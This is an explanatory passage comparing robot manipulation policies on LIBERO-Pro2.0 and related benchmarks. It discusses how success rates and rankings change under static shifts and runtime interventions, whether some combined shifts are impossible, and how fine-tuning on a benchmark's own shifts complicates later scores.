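Runtime interventions lowered success rates by an average of 26.5 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT dropped the most, by 32.5 points, and LingBot-VA, a world-action model, dropped the least, by 16.7. Static shifts lowered success rates more, by 32.1 points on average. The table gives success rates in percent for the five policies that scored above 97% on the original tasks.

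| Policy | Original | Static shifts | Runtime interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |

These five policies are only 1.4 points apart on the original tasks. The altered tasks lower their scores by different amounts, leaving them 17.2 points apart under runtime interventions and 15.3 under static shifts. Over all 17 policies, the original ranking still correlates at about 0.93 with the runtime ranking and 0.77 with the static one. The altered tasks therefore mainly help to compare strong policies, since the original tasks could already identify weak ones.

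A separate benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports this result. It tested seven policies on all 40 tasks with 22 other perturbations at three severities. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95.0% of the original runs, but in the altered runs GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.4% and AVA-VLA in 49.7%.

The gap between policies can depend heavily on how severe the image corruption is. With mild motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its original success rate and TBD-VLA kept about 68%. With strong blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 2.2%, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68%.

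### A lead that depends on two obstacles

LingBot-VA's lead in LIBERO-Pro2.0 comes largely from two of the 20 runtime interventions. One blocks the place where the robot should put the object, and the other puts an obstacle in the arm's path. LingBot-VA succeeded in 97% and 93% of these runs, while no other policy exceeded 24% in either. Without these two interventions, MolmoAct2 would lead 82.8% to 80.4%.

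When the object drops on the way to its destination, LingBot-VA recovers in about 1% of runs, compared with 67% for MolmoAct2. The better choice of policy therefore depends on whether cluttered tables or dropped objects are the main concern, even though LingBot-VA ranks first on average.

Floor and ceiling effects appear here too. Under the static change in control timing, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of runs. Restating the instruction during the task had almost no effect on the strongest policies.

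### Some combined shifts may be impossible

LIBERO-Pro2.0 also tests five policies under combined shifts. The policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs with a changed opening, which alters how an object must be inserted, and in 87% to 99% with a recoloured object. With both changes, they succeeded in 9% to 13%. The paper presents this as evidence that robustness to single shifts does not carry over to combinations.

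The combined shifts may also have made most of the tasks impossible. If one of the eight tasks were still possible and the other seven were not, the result would be 12.5%, which is the figure reported. It is also strange that a colour change, harmless by itself, would hurt five different policies so badly. The human checks described in the paper cover the 1,648 versions with single shifts. A person controlling the robot could test whether the combined tasks are still possible.

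### Training on one set of shifts

Policies can train on the shifts in a robot benchmark as easily as classifiers can train on image corruptions. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with LIBERO-Plus's shifts. The resulting model scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 67.9% for a version trained on the four original LIBERO suites. The gap was larger when the camera view changed, at 92.8% against 55.6%.

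In LIBERO-Pro2.0, which includes both versions of the policy, the extra training gave no advantage. The fine-tuned policy scored 59.2% under static shifts and 63.8% under runtime interventions, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% for the other version. Even with a fixed change in camera position and angle, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 10% of runs, compared with 14% for the other version. Image classifiers' gains on ImageNet-C similarly shrank on the unfamiliar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar.

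Scores on LIBERO-Pro2.0 will become harder to interpret for the same reason, because it provides 39,390 training runs with the same kinds of shift that it tests. In the paper's experiment, fine-tuning the policy π0.5 on five kinds of shift raised its average success under those shifts from 47.9% to 70.1% on tasks left out of the fine-tuning. With obstacles in the path, success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, so the obstacle tasks were possible. A later policy could score high because it adapts well to unfamiliar shifts or because it was trained on these ones.
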